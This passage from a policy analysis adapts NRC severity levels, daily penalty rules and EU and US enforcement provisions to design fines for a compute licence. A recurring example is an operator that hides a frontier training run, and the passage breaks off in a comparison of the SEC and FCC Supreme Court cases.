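The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published an Enforcement Policy since 1980, and the August 2025 edition (NRC, 2025) defines four severity levels. Level I covers violations that had, or could have had, serious consequences for safety or security. Level II is for significant consequences and level III for moderate ones. Level IV violations are of more than minor concern but had little or no potential to cause harm. The NRC considers civil penalties only for levels I to III, which it calls escalated enforcement.

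Words like "serious" and "significant" do not separate the levels very well, so the NRC also gives examples for 15 areas of activity and applies four tests:

- Actual consequences, such as a release of radiation above the legal limits or damage to a reactor core.
- Potential consequences. The violation must have created a credible route to an accident or a security failure.
- Obstruction of oversight, for instance through false records, missing reports or changes made without approval.
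- Wilfulness, which includes careless disregard for the rules as well as deliberate violation. The NRC considers how senior the people involved were, what they intended and whether anyone profited.

A compute regulator would rely heavily on the test of potential consequences, since most violations would probably cause no visible harm. NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Revisions* explains how the agency's staff apply this test. A near miss can reach level I if no barrier was left, something had started to go wrong or very nearly had, and only luck prevented the harm. Violations at the lower end left at least one reliable barrier in place. This scale would suit the theft of model weights quite well, because an inspector can check which locks, guards and access controls were working. It suits training runs less well, because there is no agreed list of the barriers between a dangerous model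 and a catastrophe.

Obstructing oversight does not automatically count as a serious violation. When a licensee fails to make a required report, the NRC normally bases the severity level on the importance of what the licensee should have reported. This rule is sensible where the regulator can find out afterwards what happened, but it is less helpful when the violator has destroyed the evidence.

### Base penalties by licensee and level

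The base penalty is the starting amount for a violation before the NRC considers the licensee's conduct. It depends on the type of licensee and the severity level. Level I carries 100% of the amount for that type of licensee, level II 80% and level III 50%.

| Type of licensee | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | $360,000 | $288,000 | $180,000 |
| Makers of the most sensitive nuclear fuel, uranium conversion plants | $180,000 | $144,000 | $90,000 |
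| Other fuel plants, spent fuel stores | $90,000 | $72,000 | $45,000 |
| Test reactors, waste sites, industrial radiographers and other large users of materials | $36,000 | $28,800 | $18,000 |
| Research reactors, universities, medical and other small users | $18,000 | $14,400 | $9,000 |

The NRC considers the gravity of the violation first and the licensee's ability to pay second. But it judges ability to pay by the class of licensee, so a rich company can belong to a class with low penalties. In July 2025 the NRC proposed a $9,000 penalty against Alcoa, according to the NRC's *News Releases* (2025). Alcoa, an aluminium manufacturer, had revenue of about $12 billion in 2024, or $9,000 roughly every 24 seconds. Six months earlier, the agency had proposed the same penalty against Paramount Builders for a level III violation (NRC, 2025).

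The schedule's penalties barely depend on what the violator gained, with two exceptions. For lost radioactive material, the NRC sets the base penalty at about three times the average cost of proper disposal. A licensee that dumped a source to save money would therefore lose on average if the NRC caught more than one in three such cases. For deliberately working without a licence to save money, the NRC will normally charge up to three times the base penalty.

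By law, the NRC cannot charge more than $372,240 per violation per day. That limit should have risen with inflation in January 2026, but the government shutdown left no consumer price index for October 2025. The White House budget office told every agency to cancel its increase, and the NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) confirmed that the old limit would stay. At 3% inflation, the freeze keeps the limit about $11,000 lower than it would have been. The 2027 adjustment will also need the missing index, because it compares October 2026 with October 2025. A compute law should name a substitute index if it sets fines as fixed sums, but would not need one if it based the cap on turnover or replacement cost.

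### From no penalty to twice the base

After choosing the level, NRC staff work through four decision points:

1. Has the licensee had another escalated action in the past two years, or since the inspection before last if that is longer? If not, and the violation is at level III and not wilful, the staff skip the next question.
2. Does the licensee deserve credit for finding the violation? It usually does if it discovered the problem itself before anything went wrong. It can also get credit if the NRC found a problem that the licensee could not reasonably have found sooner.
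3. Did the licensee correct the problem promptly and thoroughly?
4. Do the circumstances justify departing from the normal result?

Unless the staff use the discretion in the last step, there are only three possible results.

| Credit for finding the violation | Credit for correcting it | Normal result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No penalty |
| Yes | No | Base penalty |
| No | Yes | Base penalty |
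| No | No | Twice the base penalty |
| Not considered (first level III violation, not wilful) | Yes | No penalty |
| Not considered (first level III violation, not wilful) | No | Base penalty |

This gives licensees a strong reason to look for problems and fix them. Even a level I violation can end without a fine if the licensee finds it and corrects it well. That works when a violation saves the licensee little. But if the reference operator could sell its new model for 60 days, report itself and pay nothing, it would keep the whole $600 million.

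The legal limit on penalties also narrows the gap between penalties at the top of the scale. A reactor operator with a doubled level III penalty pays $360,000. A doubled level I penalty would be $720,000, but the limit reduces it to $372,240. Unless the NRC also imposes daily penalties, the much more serious violation costs only $12,240 more. A compute regulator should set its base penalties far enough below the cap to leave room for increases.

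### The revision of February 2026

The Commission approved a revised policy in November 2025, subject to edits (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). The policy took effect on February 27, 2026. The list of changes includes new rules on lost material and many new examples, but no new way of calculating penalties (NRC, 2026). The revised text attached to the chairman's vote keeps the same four decision points and three results (Wright, *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*).

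Some of the smaller changes would matter a great deal for a hidden training run. Wilful violations now typically start at level III. So does obstruction by a company official if the NRC would probably have decided differently without it. If the decision would probably have been the same, obstruction alone typically falls to level IV.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to keep the old wording. Another comment objected that "likely" was too vague a basis for escalated enforcement and suggested "more probable than not". The staff refused, saying that no two cases are the same. The objection would be stronger if billions of dollars depended on the word. An operator that hid a run would argue that the regulator would have approved it, and the regulator would struggle to prove otherwise because the operator had prevented the review. A compute law should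 not grade concealment by what the regulator would have decided.

The revision also changes the date from which NRC staff judge whether a licensee corrected a violation promptly. Under the August 2025 edition, if the NRC found the violation, that date was normally the day the NRC pointed it out. It is now normally the day the licensee first knew of the violation. An operator that hid a run on purpose knew from the start, so it could hardly claim to have acted promptly.

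The August 2025 edition contradicted itself on which year's penalty amounts to use. The amount now depends on the date of the assessment, not the violation, according to *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. This at least stops inflation from shrinking the fine for a breach that takes years to discover.

### Why reactor findings rarely lead to fines

The NRC handles most violations at power reactors through a separate system, the Reactor Oversight Process, which it introduced in 2000. Inspectors' findings receive a colour instead of a severity level. Green means very low significance, and white, yellow and red mark increasing significance. For many findings, analysts estimate how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than 1 in a million is green, and an increase of more than 1 in 10,000 is red.

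A worse colour normally brings more inspections. The NRC considers a fine for a violation graded by colour only if the violation had actual consequences. The reasoning is that a plant with a faulty pump needs a repair and closer supervision, and a fine provides neither. Wilful violations and those that obstruct oversight are still graded by severity level and can bring fines.

A compute regulator could not yet copy the colour-coded severity grades. Engineers can calculate how much a faulty pump or valve adds to the risk because they have decades of data on how often these parts fail, but nobody can calculate how much an undeclared training run adds.

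When the NRC wants a licensee to stop operating, it issues an order. It does not intend its fines to put a licensee out of business or leave it too short of money to run its plant safely. A fine also does not itself shut down running equipment, whereas the NRC can make an order effective immediately, before any hearing, if safety requires it or the violation was wilful.

Suspension can also cost an operator far more than a fine. The reference site takes in $27.4 million a day, so losing one day's revenue would cost its operator 76 times the top base penalty for a reactor. The threat of suspension may explain much of the discipline among reactor operators, so it would be misleading to credit that discipline to the fines.

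### The NRC's record

The NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions*. Of these, 46 involved users of nuclear materials, 23 involved operating reactors and two involved fuel facilities. Only 12 came with a proposed civil penalty, none of them against a reactor operator. Those penalties totaled $203,400, or about a minute of the reference operator's revenue. In 2024 the total was $188,000 from 14 actions, all against users of nuclear materials.

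The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 treats the large share of violations without fines as evidence that most licensees find and correct violations themselves, which is what the programme is meant to achieve. Other results fit that view. NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts 90 of the 95 reactors in the top performance category for 2025. The NRC also reported that 156 security inspections at power plants that year produced 59 findings of very low significance and only two escalated actions.

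A sceptic would answer that the NRC's own rules produce the result. A licensee pays no fine for a first, non-wilful level III violation if it fixes the problem, even if an NRC inspector found it. A notice without a fine is therefore weak evidence that the licensee was looking for its own mistakes. The NRC's inspections also determine the performance categories, so the categories are not independent evidence that its approach works.

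One 2024 case supports either reading. A senior technician at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia falsified records of radiation and contamination surveys. The NRC graded the problem at severity level III and imposed no fine. Unless the NRC used its discretion, the company must have earned credit for both finding and correcting the problem. The policy uses this credit to reward an employer for catching a dishonest employee. But the company paid nothing for the falsification, even though workers rely on those records to know where the radiation is.

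The NRC's largest fine followed a much worse case. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. In 2005 the NRC proposed fining the operator, a subsidiary of the power company FirstEnergy, $5.45 million. That is about 27 times the total for 2025, and the NRC could reach it only by charging for many days of violation.

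Even so, the fine was small for FirstEnergy, which had revenue of about $12 billion a year. A fine equal to the same share of the reference operator's revenue would be about $45 million. The plant stayed shut for two years, and repairs and replacement power cost about $600 million, more than 100 times the fine. In 2006 the plant's operator also agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC.

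Reactor operators have inspectors permanently on site and can lose large sums in a shutdown, so the record provides little evidence on whether fines of this size deter anyone. A compute regulator that copied only the fines would leave out most of the pressure on operators to comply.

### Higher penalties for repeat offenders

The best evidence on escalating penalties comes from air pollution enforcement. Under the US Clean Air Act, the EPA can label a plant a high-priority violator if its violations are serious or repeated. The plant then faces closer scrutiny and larger fines until it resolves all its outstanding violations.

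Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, used enforcement records to estimate how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment. They simulated what would happen if the regulator ignored a plant's history. With total fines unchanged, the damage from pollution would rise by 164%. To keep the damage at its original level, fines would have to rise by 519%.

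Escalation works in this model because plants invest partly to avoid or escape the expensive status. The regulator can then be lenient with the many plants that will fix their problems anyway and save the heavy fines for the rest. These simulated results depend on how well the model describes the plants' decisions, but the effects are large enough that a moderate error would not change the conclusion.

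The approach works well for weak security and careless reporting, which an operator might repeat several times, but poorly for undeclared runs. A polluting plant gains a little from each violation, while a single undeclared run can earn $600 million. A light first fine would let the operator keep most of that money, so the fine for a first undeclared run has to be large enough to deter on its own.

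A compute regulator would also need to look back further than the NRC's two years. At a 15% yearly chance of detection, it would discover only 28% of violations within that time. It could count each violation for five years after proving it, and apply the record to the whole undertaking so that an operator could not escape it by opening a new subsidiary.

### A severity table for compute licences

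The table below adapts the NRC's levels to the six breaches of a compute licence. The base penalties are 60% of the cap for level I, 25% for level II and 5% for level III. The dollar amounts assume the reference operator's cap of $4.4 billion. The percentages are a proposal, chosen to fit the calculations for the undeclared run. A regulator with better evidence on gains and detection should change them.

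| Breach | Level III: $220 million | Level II: $1.1 billion | Level I: $2.64 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not registering | Registering a site late by mistake | Keeping new capacity off the books | Deliberately running a whole site without a licence |
| Hiding a training run | Declaring a run late after an honest error | Failing to declare a run through carelessness | Concealing a run on purpose |
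| False reports | An error that the regulator relied on | A careless error about a serious incident | A deliberate lie about a run, a site's capacity or a serious incident |
| Refusing inspectors | A short delay with no loss of evidence | Withholding routine records | Keeping inspectors from a run's logs, or destroying them |
| Weak security | One safeguard missing while others worked | Model weights left without a working safeguard | Stolen weights, or a theft that failed only by luck |
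| Defying a suspension order | Stopping late because of a technical fault | Carelessly leaving part of the work running | Knowingly carrying on |

Level IV would cover small errors, such as a misfiled form, and carry no fine if the operator corrected them on time. Refusing to correct a small violation would make it more serious, as it does under the NRC's policy.

Refusing entry to inspectors should be graded as a severe violation, even though it is easy to detect. Suppose inspectors would certainly find a hidden run if admitted, and turning them away cuts the chance of finding it to 25%. If the fine for the hidden run is $2.64 billion, refusing saves the operator an expected $1.98 billion. A level I penalty for the refusal would be enough to deter it, but a level II penalty would be too small.

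A much smaller fine would deter weak security. If an operator saves $10 million a year by spending less on security, a fine of about $67 million would deter it. The level III penalty is $220 million, more than three times that amount, and the higher levels reflect the danger of losing the model weights.

The table's main weakness is its penalty for carelessness. A level II penalty of $1.1 billion with a 25% chance of detection costs an operator $275 million on average, less than half of what it earns from the undeclared run. Executives might then deliberately avoid learning what their engineers were training. The law should therefore set a minimum fine at every level, equal to the gain divided by the regulator's published estimate of the chance of detection. For an operator that reports itself, the minimum would be the gain alone.

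### Grading the undeclared run

Under the NRC's tests, the undeclared run might not rank very high. It caused no known harm, and nobody can say how much harm it might have caused. If the regulator would have approved it anyway, the obstruction alone would typically count as level IV. Only the wilfulness would raise it to level III. The base penalty would be $180,000 at the rates for a power reactor, or $360,000 if the NRC doubled it. The operator's gain is more than 1,600 times the larger figure.

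A compute regulator has good reason to put deliberate concealment at the top of the severity scale. Outside evidence such as power use cannot reveal a hidden run, so the regulator relies on the operator's declaration to know when to ask whether a run is safe. An operator that deliberately withholds the declaration decides that question for everyone else. However, some hidden runs will have been harmless, and a $2.64 billion fine for a harmless run looks harsh. The regulator could allow for this by setting the size threshold for declarations high enough to exclude routine work.

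At level I, the reference operator's base fine is $2.64 billion. It gets no credit for finding the violation, since its managers knew about it from the start. If it hands over the logs and withdraws the model until the regulator has reviewed it, the fine stays at the base. If it fights the investigation, the fine would double to $5.28 billion, but the cap reduces it to $4.4 billion. The regulator should depart from the NRC's new timing rule for prompt correction here, because an operator that had already lost all credit by hiding the run would have no reason to cooperate once the regulator found it.

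The false report that concealed the run should not count as a second violation, because almost any hidden run needs one, but destroying the logs should, because the operator makes a separate decision to do it. Level I fines for the hidden run and the log destruction total $5.28 billion, and with a 15% chance of detection the expected penalty is $792 million. If the operator keeps the logs, the chance of detection is 25% but the fine is only $2.64 billion, so the expected penalty falls to $660 million and the operator does better to keep them. If both violations shared a single cap of $4.4 billion, as linked breaches do under the GDPR, the expected penalty would be $660 million either way, so the law would need to give obstruction its own cap.

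The $660 million is only 10% more than the operator's gain. If the 60-day lead was worth $1.2 billion, the floor would require a fine of $4.8 billion, which is above the $4.4 billion cap. A fine at the cap would deter the operator only if the chance of detection were above 27%. The grade also does not depend on how long a breach lasts. An operator that defied a suspension order would face the same base penalty of $2.64 billion after one day or a hundred, and the site would take in that much revenue in about 96 days.

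## Charging for each day a violation continues

Legislatures can charge a fine for each day a violation continues, so that longer violations cost more.

US statutes commonly treat each day of a breach as a separate violation, so the maximum penalty grows with the number of days. EU law uses the periodic penalty payment, a daily sum that starts on a date the authority chooses and runs until the company obeys an order. A company can avoid the EU payment entirely by complying before that date, but under the US approach it remains liable for the days it was already in breach.

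### Past days and future days

A regulator can impose a periodic penalty payment only after it has discovered the breach and issued an order. If the regulator found the undeclared run a year late, the payment would not cover the 60 days of training, but it could still force the operator to hand over its logs or withdraw the model.

The two charges also need different rates. A penalty for past days needs the usual multiplier for the chance of detection. The undeclared run earns $10 million a day, so the rate would have to exceed $40 million a day at a 25% chance of detection and about $67 million at 15%. A periodic penalty payment needs no multiplier, because the regulator already knows about the breach. It only has to exceed what the operator gains from each further day of disobedience.

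The best-known periodic penalty payment comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), which regulates the largest online platforms. According to Better Regulation's *Article 31 Periodic penalty payments*, the European Commission can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. The Commission can use the charge to make the company carry out specified measures or supply correct and complete information. For the reference operator, the limit is $13.7 million a day, or $5 billion over a full year.

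In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. It also threatened periodic penalty payments if Apple failed to end the breach, according to the decision as quoted by PYMNTS. The limit on those payments was about $54 million a day, based on Apple's 2024 revenue of $391 billion. Apple had 60 days to comply and announced new terms on the last day. It might have changed its terms anyway, but the timing suggests the deadline mattered.

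Under Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can similarly fine a company up to 5% of its daily worldwide turnover for each day it withholds information that the authority has demanded.

### The gap in the EU AI Act

The AI Act does not clearly let the European Commission charge providers of general-purpose AI models for each day a violation continues. The Commission's published version of Article 101 includes what to consider when fixing "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", but nothing in the article grants the power to impose a periodic penalty payment. The paragraph on court review mentions only fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, likewise defines its scope as evaluations of models and proceedings for fines.

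The stray phrase would be a weak basis for charging a company $13.7 million a day, even if a regulator argued that it shows what lawmakers intended. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers over model providers. The mildest is the power to demand documents, and a provider that ignores such a demand faces a fine under Article 101.

The EU did add a daily charge in July 2026, but it applies to AI systems, the products built on models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c* marks every paragraph of that article as new. The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) lets the AI Office use periodic penalty payments to make a company:

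- submit to an investigation or inspection
- answer a formal request for information
- correct a breach
- keep a commitment that the office has made binding.

The power covers systems whose developer, or another company in the same undertaking, developed the underlying model. It also covers systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include systems that police forces and banks provide.

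If the reference operator sold a chatbot built on its own model, the AI Office could therefore charge it by the day to enforce an order about the chatbot. If the operator breached its duties as the model's provider, the Commission could only fine it up to 3% of turnover. A longer breach can still bring a larger fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider how long the breach lasted.

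Article 75c is also badly worded. It limits the daily payment to 5% of the "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". Read literally, this could allow a daily payment of 5% of a whole year's turnover, or $5 billion a day for the reference operator. A court would surely apply "average daily" to both measures, but a compute law should copy the clearer wording of the Digital Markets Act.

### US daily rates applied to the undeclared run

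No legislature wrote the US rates for a compute licence. They are borrowed here to compare their scale.

The NRC's limit of $372,240 per violation per day is the only one of these US rates already in force. Under its August 2025 Enforcement Policy, the NRC may charge by the day when a licensee knew of a violation of at least severity level III and had a clear chance to prevent, find and correct it. Staff consider the consequences, how long the violation lasted, whether it was wilful, how far managers were to blame and how the licensee responded. They charge the ordinary base penalty for the first day, then add a daily sum, which can be below the legal limit, for some or all of the remaining days.

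For the undeclared run, a base penalty of $180,000 plus 59 days of penalties at the daily limit would total about $22.1 million. If the staff decided against daily penalties, the total would stay at $180,000. The total therefore depends much more on the agency's discretion than on the severity level.

The other US rates come from bills in Congress. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July 2026, proposes three.

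- Up to $1 million per violation per day for breaching most duties, such as publishing a safety framework, reporting serious incidents and arranging independent audits.
- Up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order that suspends or restricts a model.
- A flat $10,000 a day for a large developer that works on or operates a frontier model without registering, gives false information when it registers, or fails to pay the registration fee on time.

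At $10,000 a day, the fine for a year without registering would be $3.65 million, which the reference operator takes in every 19 minutes. The bill may allow much more, because its general penalty of $1 million a day applies to any violation of the same section. A court would probably apply the specific rate for registration, but the text does not exclude the general one. For 60 days without registering, the fine would be $600,000 at the specific rate or $60 million at the general rate. The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, mentions only the higher rate.

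The GRID Act (S. 3852), which Senator Josh Hawley introduced on February 11, 2026, would restrict large data centers that draw power from the electric grid. The minimum penalty would be $1 million a day, according to congress.wiki, a website that summarises bills. The site lists no progress on the bill since its introduction.

U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, would require data centers with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts to report their electricity and water use. An operator that negligently failed to report would pay up to $50,000 a day. One that knowingly failed to report, or knowingly filed a false report, would pay up to $100,000 a day. These reports could help a compute regulator find unregistered sites, but even at the higher rate, a full year of fines would total only $36.5 million.

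The table applies each rate to the undeclared run. The last column shows how long a breach would have to continue for the total to reach $2.4 billion, the fine needed at a 25% chance of detection. The table treats the EU rate as if it counted past days, but that rate would start only after an order.

| Source of the rate | Charge per day | Total for 60 days | Time to reach $2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
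| FRONTIER Act, not registering | $10,000 | $600,000 | About 660 years |
| Warner bill, negligent failure to report | $50,000 | $3 million | About 130 years |
| Warner bill, knowing failure or false report | $100,000 | $6 million | About 66 years |
| NRC limit | $372,240 | $22.3 million | About 18 years |
| FRONTIER Act, most duties | $1 million | $60 million | 6.6 years |
| GRID Act, minimum | $1 million | $60 million | 6.6 years |
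| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million | $600 million | 240 days |
| Digital Markets Act, 5% of daily turnover | $13.7 million | $822 million | 175 days |

Only the 5% rate produces a fine larger than the $600 million gain, and it would deter the run only if the chance of detection were above 73%. If detection were certain, the operator would break even at $10 million a day and keep at least 90% of its gain at the remaining rates in the table.

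### When it pays to defy an order

Daily charges ought to work best against an operator that openly defies a suspension order, but the existing rates look too low to deter even that operator.

If the reference operator obeyed an order to shut its site, it would lose $27.4 million a day in revenue. It would still have to pay for the buildings, chips and most of the staff, so its main saving would be electricity. A one-gigawatt site uses at least 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, which would cost just under $2 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. Defying the order is therefore worth about $25 million a day. The operator would keep about $15 million of that after paying the FRONTIER Act's daily fine of $10 million, or about $11 million after paying a fine of 5% of daily turnover.

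Let r be the daily charge as a share of the group's daily turnover, s the site's share of that turnover, and m the share of the site's revenue that the operator would lose, after savings, by shutting down. The charge outweighs the benefit of defiance when

r > m × s

For the reference operator, s is 10% and m is about 93%, so the charge would have to exceed 9.3% of daily turnover. For an independent company that owned only this site, the charge would have to exceed 93%. Under a 5% limit, that company would pay $1.37 million a day while taking in $27.4 million.

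The daily charge, like the cap, is better based on the cost of replacing the site than on turnover. A daily charge of 0.1% of the reference site's $44 billion replacement cost would be $44 million, whoever owned the site.

The FRONTIER Act would also limit how long daily fines could accumulate. A provisional emergency order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the government can renew it only after a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. An operator that defied both orders for the full 135 days would owe at most $1.35 billion at one violation per day, while the site took in $3.7 billion. The bill suspends models rather than sites, so this comparison assumes that the site does only the forbidden work.

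The other penalties for defiance may matter more than the daily fine. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a court would have to order compliance once the government showed a violation, and anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years. Whether the company pays $10 million or $25 million a day will probably matter little to an executive facing prison.

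### What counts as one violation

A rate "per violation per day" doesn't specify how to count the violations in a day. Suppose a hidden run like the undeclared one used four smaller sites and produced three models, and the operator sold those models to 1,000 business customers. The table assumes $1 million for each violation and 60 days of breach.

| What the law counts | Violations per day | Total for 60 days |
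|---|---|---|
| Each training run | 1 | $60 million |
| Each model | 3 | $180 million |
| Each site | 4 | $240 million |
| Each customer | 1,000 | $60 billion |

Courts sometimes count violations in ways that produce very large totals. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The rate was only $1,250 per violation, but the court counted individual communications such as brochures, which brought the number of violations to more than 240,000.

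Operators could also exploit each way of counting. If the law counted sites, an operator using four sites could cut its fine by three quarters by moving the run to one large site, without making the model any safer. If it counted models, the operator could release one version instead of three. Counting customers would bring the fine closer to what the operator earned, but an operator that used the model only internally would pay nothing.

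A fine for each run works best for undeclared training, because the violation is the failure to declare a run. An operator might then split one large run into several smaller ones that each fall below the declaration threshold. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model addresses a similar problem by adding the computing used for later fine-tuning to that used for the original training. A compute law could do the same, and count linked runs at different sites as one.

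The total fine can also grow with the number of companies involved. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who knowingly helped to continue the forbidden work. If a developer, its parent company and its landlord all defied the order, each could owe $10 million a day. The combined $30 million would exceed the $25 million gained from continuing, but a sensible daily rate should not depend on how many companies a group contains.

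The order would also normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. The bill does not specify whether running five such versions counts as one violation or five. At $10 million per violation, the daily limit could range from $10 million to $50 million.

### A short breach with a lasting benefit

Daily charges can be too small to deter a violation that takes little time but earns money for years. If the operator used ten times as many chips, it might finish the undeclared run in six days instead of 60. At $10 million a day, the charge would fall from $600 million to $60 million, while the gain stayed the same. The regulator would also have less time to notice the run.

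The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *United States v. ITT Continental Baking Co.* (1975). A baking company had agreed not to acquire other bakeries and then did so. The lower courts treated each purchase as a single violation, with a maximum penalty of $5,000. The Supreme Court held that the breach continued while the company kept what it had bought, which allowed a penalty for each day.

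A compute law could likewise define the breach as the failure to declare a training run, a failure that continues after the training ends. Daily fines would accrue from the date the declaration was due until the operator declared the run or the regulator discovered it. Defining the breach this way greatly affects the daily rate needed to deter operators.

Suppose the regulator has a 15% chance each year of discovering the run, and the evidence lasts five years. The chance of discovery is then 15% in the first year, 12.75% in the second, and so on down to 7.8% in the fifth. To find the expected number of days charged:

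1. Assume that discovery comes in the middle of a year, so the breach has lasted about 183 days if the regulator finds it in the first year and about 548 days if it does so in the second.
2. Multiply each number of days by the chance of discovery in that year.
3. Add the five results, which gives about 442 days.

At $1 million a day, the expected penalty would be $442 million. A rate of about $1.36 million would match the $600 million gain. If the law counted only the 60 days of training, the rate would have to be about $18 million. Counting the days after training ends therefore raises the expected penalty as much as multiplying the rate by 13. These figures leave out the interest the operator earns before it pays.

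Letting daily charges accumulate over a long period discourages confession, because the amount owed grows with time. After three years, an operator that confessed would owe 1,095 days of charges. If it kept quiet for the remaining two years, it would have about a 28% chance of being caught and would pay for 401 days on average. It would therefore confess only if offered a discount of more than 63%.

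If the fine is $1.36 million a day, no discount for reporting a violation would work properly, because an operator that stayed silent would expect to pay about $545 million, which is less than its gain. At $2 million a day, staying silent would cost $802 million on average, so a reduced fine between $600 million and $802 million could remove the gain and still give the operator a reason to report.

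The definition of the breach also affects how long the regulator has to act. Under Article 75c, the AI Office has five years to use its powers, and for a continuing breach that period starts when the breach ends. If a compute law treated the training run as the breach, the period would start on the last day of training, but if the breach were the failure to declare the run, the period might not start until the operator disclosed it or the regulator found it. A legislature might want an outer limit of perhaps ten years, because after that records and memories are unlikely to support a fair case for either side.

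### Starting the clock, grace periods and appeals

It is less obvious when daily fines should start for accidental breaches. A faulty lock at a data center might go unnoticed for a year. Fining the operator from the day the lock broke would punish it for a fault it did not know about, but fining it only from the day it discovered the fault would reward it for not checking. The law could start the fines when the operator knew of the fault or should have found it through ordinary checks.

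Daily fines could also start when the regulator notifies the operator. That would work for an overdue report, but the operator would owe nothing for an undeclared training run until the regulator found it, usually after the training had ended.

A grace period gives a company time to fix a violation before daily charges begin. The FRONTIER Act would normally give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger was too imminent. Each order would also include a timeline for compliance. A few weeks of grace do the public little harm when a company has misfiled a form, but when the regulator has ordered the reference site to stop, 14 days of grace are worth about $350 million to the operator. Undeclared runs should have no grace period at all, because a run that finished within it would incur no charge.

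Pausing daily charges during an appeal gives an operator a reason to challenge every order and drag out the case. But if charges continue, an operator with a good argument might give in, because losing a 200-day appeal at $10 million a day would add $2 billion to the fine.

Under the FRONTIER Act, suing would not pause an emergency order unless the court decided otherwise. An operator would also have to challenge the validity of a final order separately, because it could not do so in the penalty case. A compute law could let daily fines accrue during a challenge but allow a court to suspend them early if the operator had a serious case. An operator that won would owe nothing. Constitutional limits on accumulated fines may require some such protection.

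### Flat, rising and minimum rates

A flat daily fine works only if it exceeds the operator's daily gain, which the regulator may not know, but one that keeps rising will eventually exceed any gain. In 1988 a federal judge fined the city of Yonkers, New York, for refusing to carry out a housing desegregation plan it had agreed to. The fine was $100 on the first day and doubled every day. An appeals court capped it at $1 million a day, and the city gave in as the daily fine approached that limit.

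A rising rate can, however, be too low to deter in its first days. Suppose the charge for defying a suspension order started at $1 million and doubled daily, reaching $16 million on the fifth day and $32 million on the sixth. An operator earning $25 million a day could defy the order for five days, pay $31 million in total and keep $94 million. A better rate would start above the best estimate of the daily gain and rise if the operator still refused to comply.

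A minimum rate keeps a timid regulator from charging too little. The FRONTIER Act's main penalties are maximums, so the government could seek far less. The GRID Act's minimum would remove that choice, but it would burden smaller operators more. A charge of $1 million a day is about 0.4% of the reference operator's daily revenue and almost 3% of CoreWeave's. congress.wiki warns that a minimum this high could lead to litigation or closures. A minimum makes most sense for deliberate breaches, with the regulator free to charge less for honest mistakes.

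The cap on the total matters as much as the daily rate. Suppose a compute law applied the $4.4 billion cap to the sum of the $2.64 billion base penalty for defying a suspension order and a charge of $44 million per day. The total would reach the cap after 40 days, and further defiance would add nothing to the fine. A daily charge should therefore fall outside the cap, since the operator can end it at any time by obeying.

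Charges for past days should stay within the cap, because the operator can do nothing to reduce them once the regulator has found the breach. For the undeclared run, the regulator could start with the base penalty of $2.64 billion and add $2 million for each day the operator failed to declare it. If the regulator discovered the run after two years, the fine would be $4.1 billion. It would reach the cap after 880 days, or about 2.4 years.

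## Imposing and collecting the fine

A fine deters an operator only if the regulator can lawfully impose it and collect it. In the United States, two recent Supreme Court decisions have partly settled what an agency can do without a jury. Constitutional and EU rules also limit the size of a fine. Slow appeals, tax deductions, insurance and underfunded subsidiaries can reduce what the operator loses.

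### Why the SEC lost and the FCC won

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury trial in "Suits at common law", roughly the cases that English law courts traditionally heard. The SEC had accused an investment adviser of securities fraud, decided the case in-house and imposed a $300,000 penalty. In June 2024 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the adviser was entitled to a jury, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024). The U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Jarkesy* describes the SEC's antifraud rules as replicating common-law fraud. The SEC has since taken to federal court the kinds of case it once tried itself, according to Arnold & Porter's *Post-Jarkesy Litigation Over the Scope of the Jury Trial Right* (2025).

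The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026) concerned fines issued by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator. AT&T and Verizon had sold their customers' location data through intermediaries. News reports in 2018 revealed abuses, including by a Missouri sheriff who obtained data by uploading irrelevant documents in place of a warrant. The FCC investigated, decided without a jury that the carriers had broken the law, and in 2024 ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million. Both paid and appealed.

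On June 4, 2026, the Court upheld the FCC's procedure 8–1 because the agency's orders did not oblige anyone to pay. A carrier could ignore an order and wait for the Department of Justice to sue, and a jury would then hear the whole case from the start.

| | SEC in *Jarkesy* | FCC in *AT&T* |
|---|---|---|
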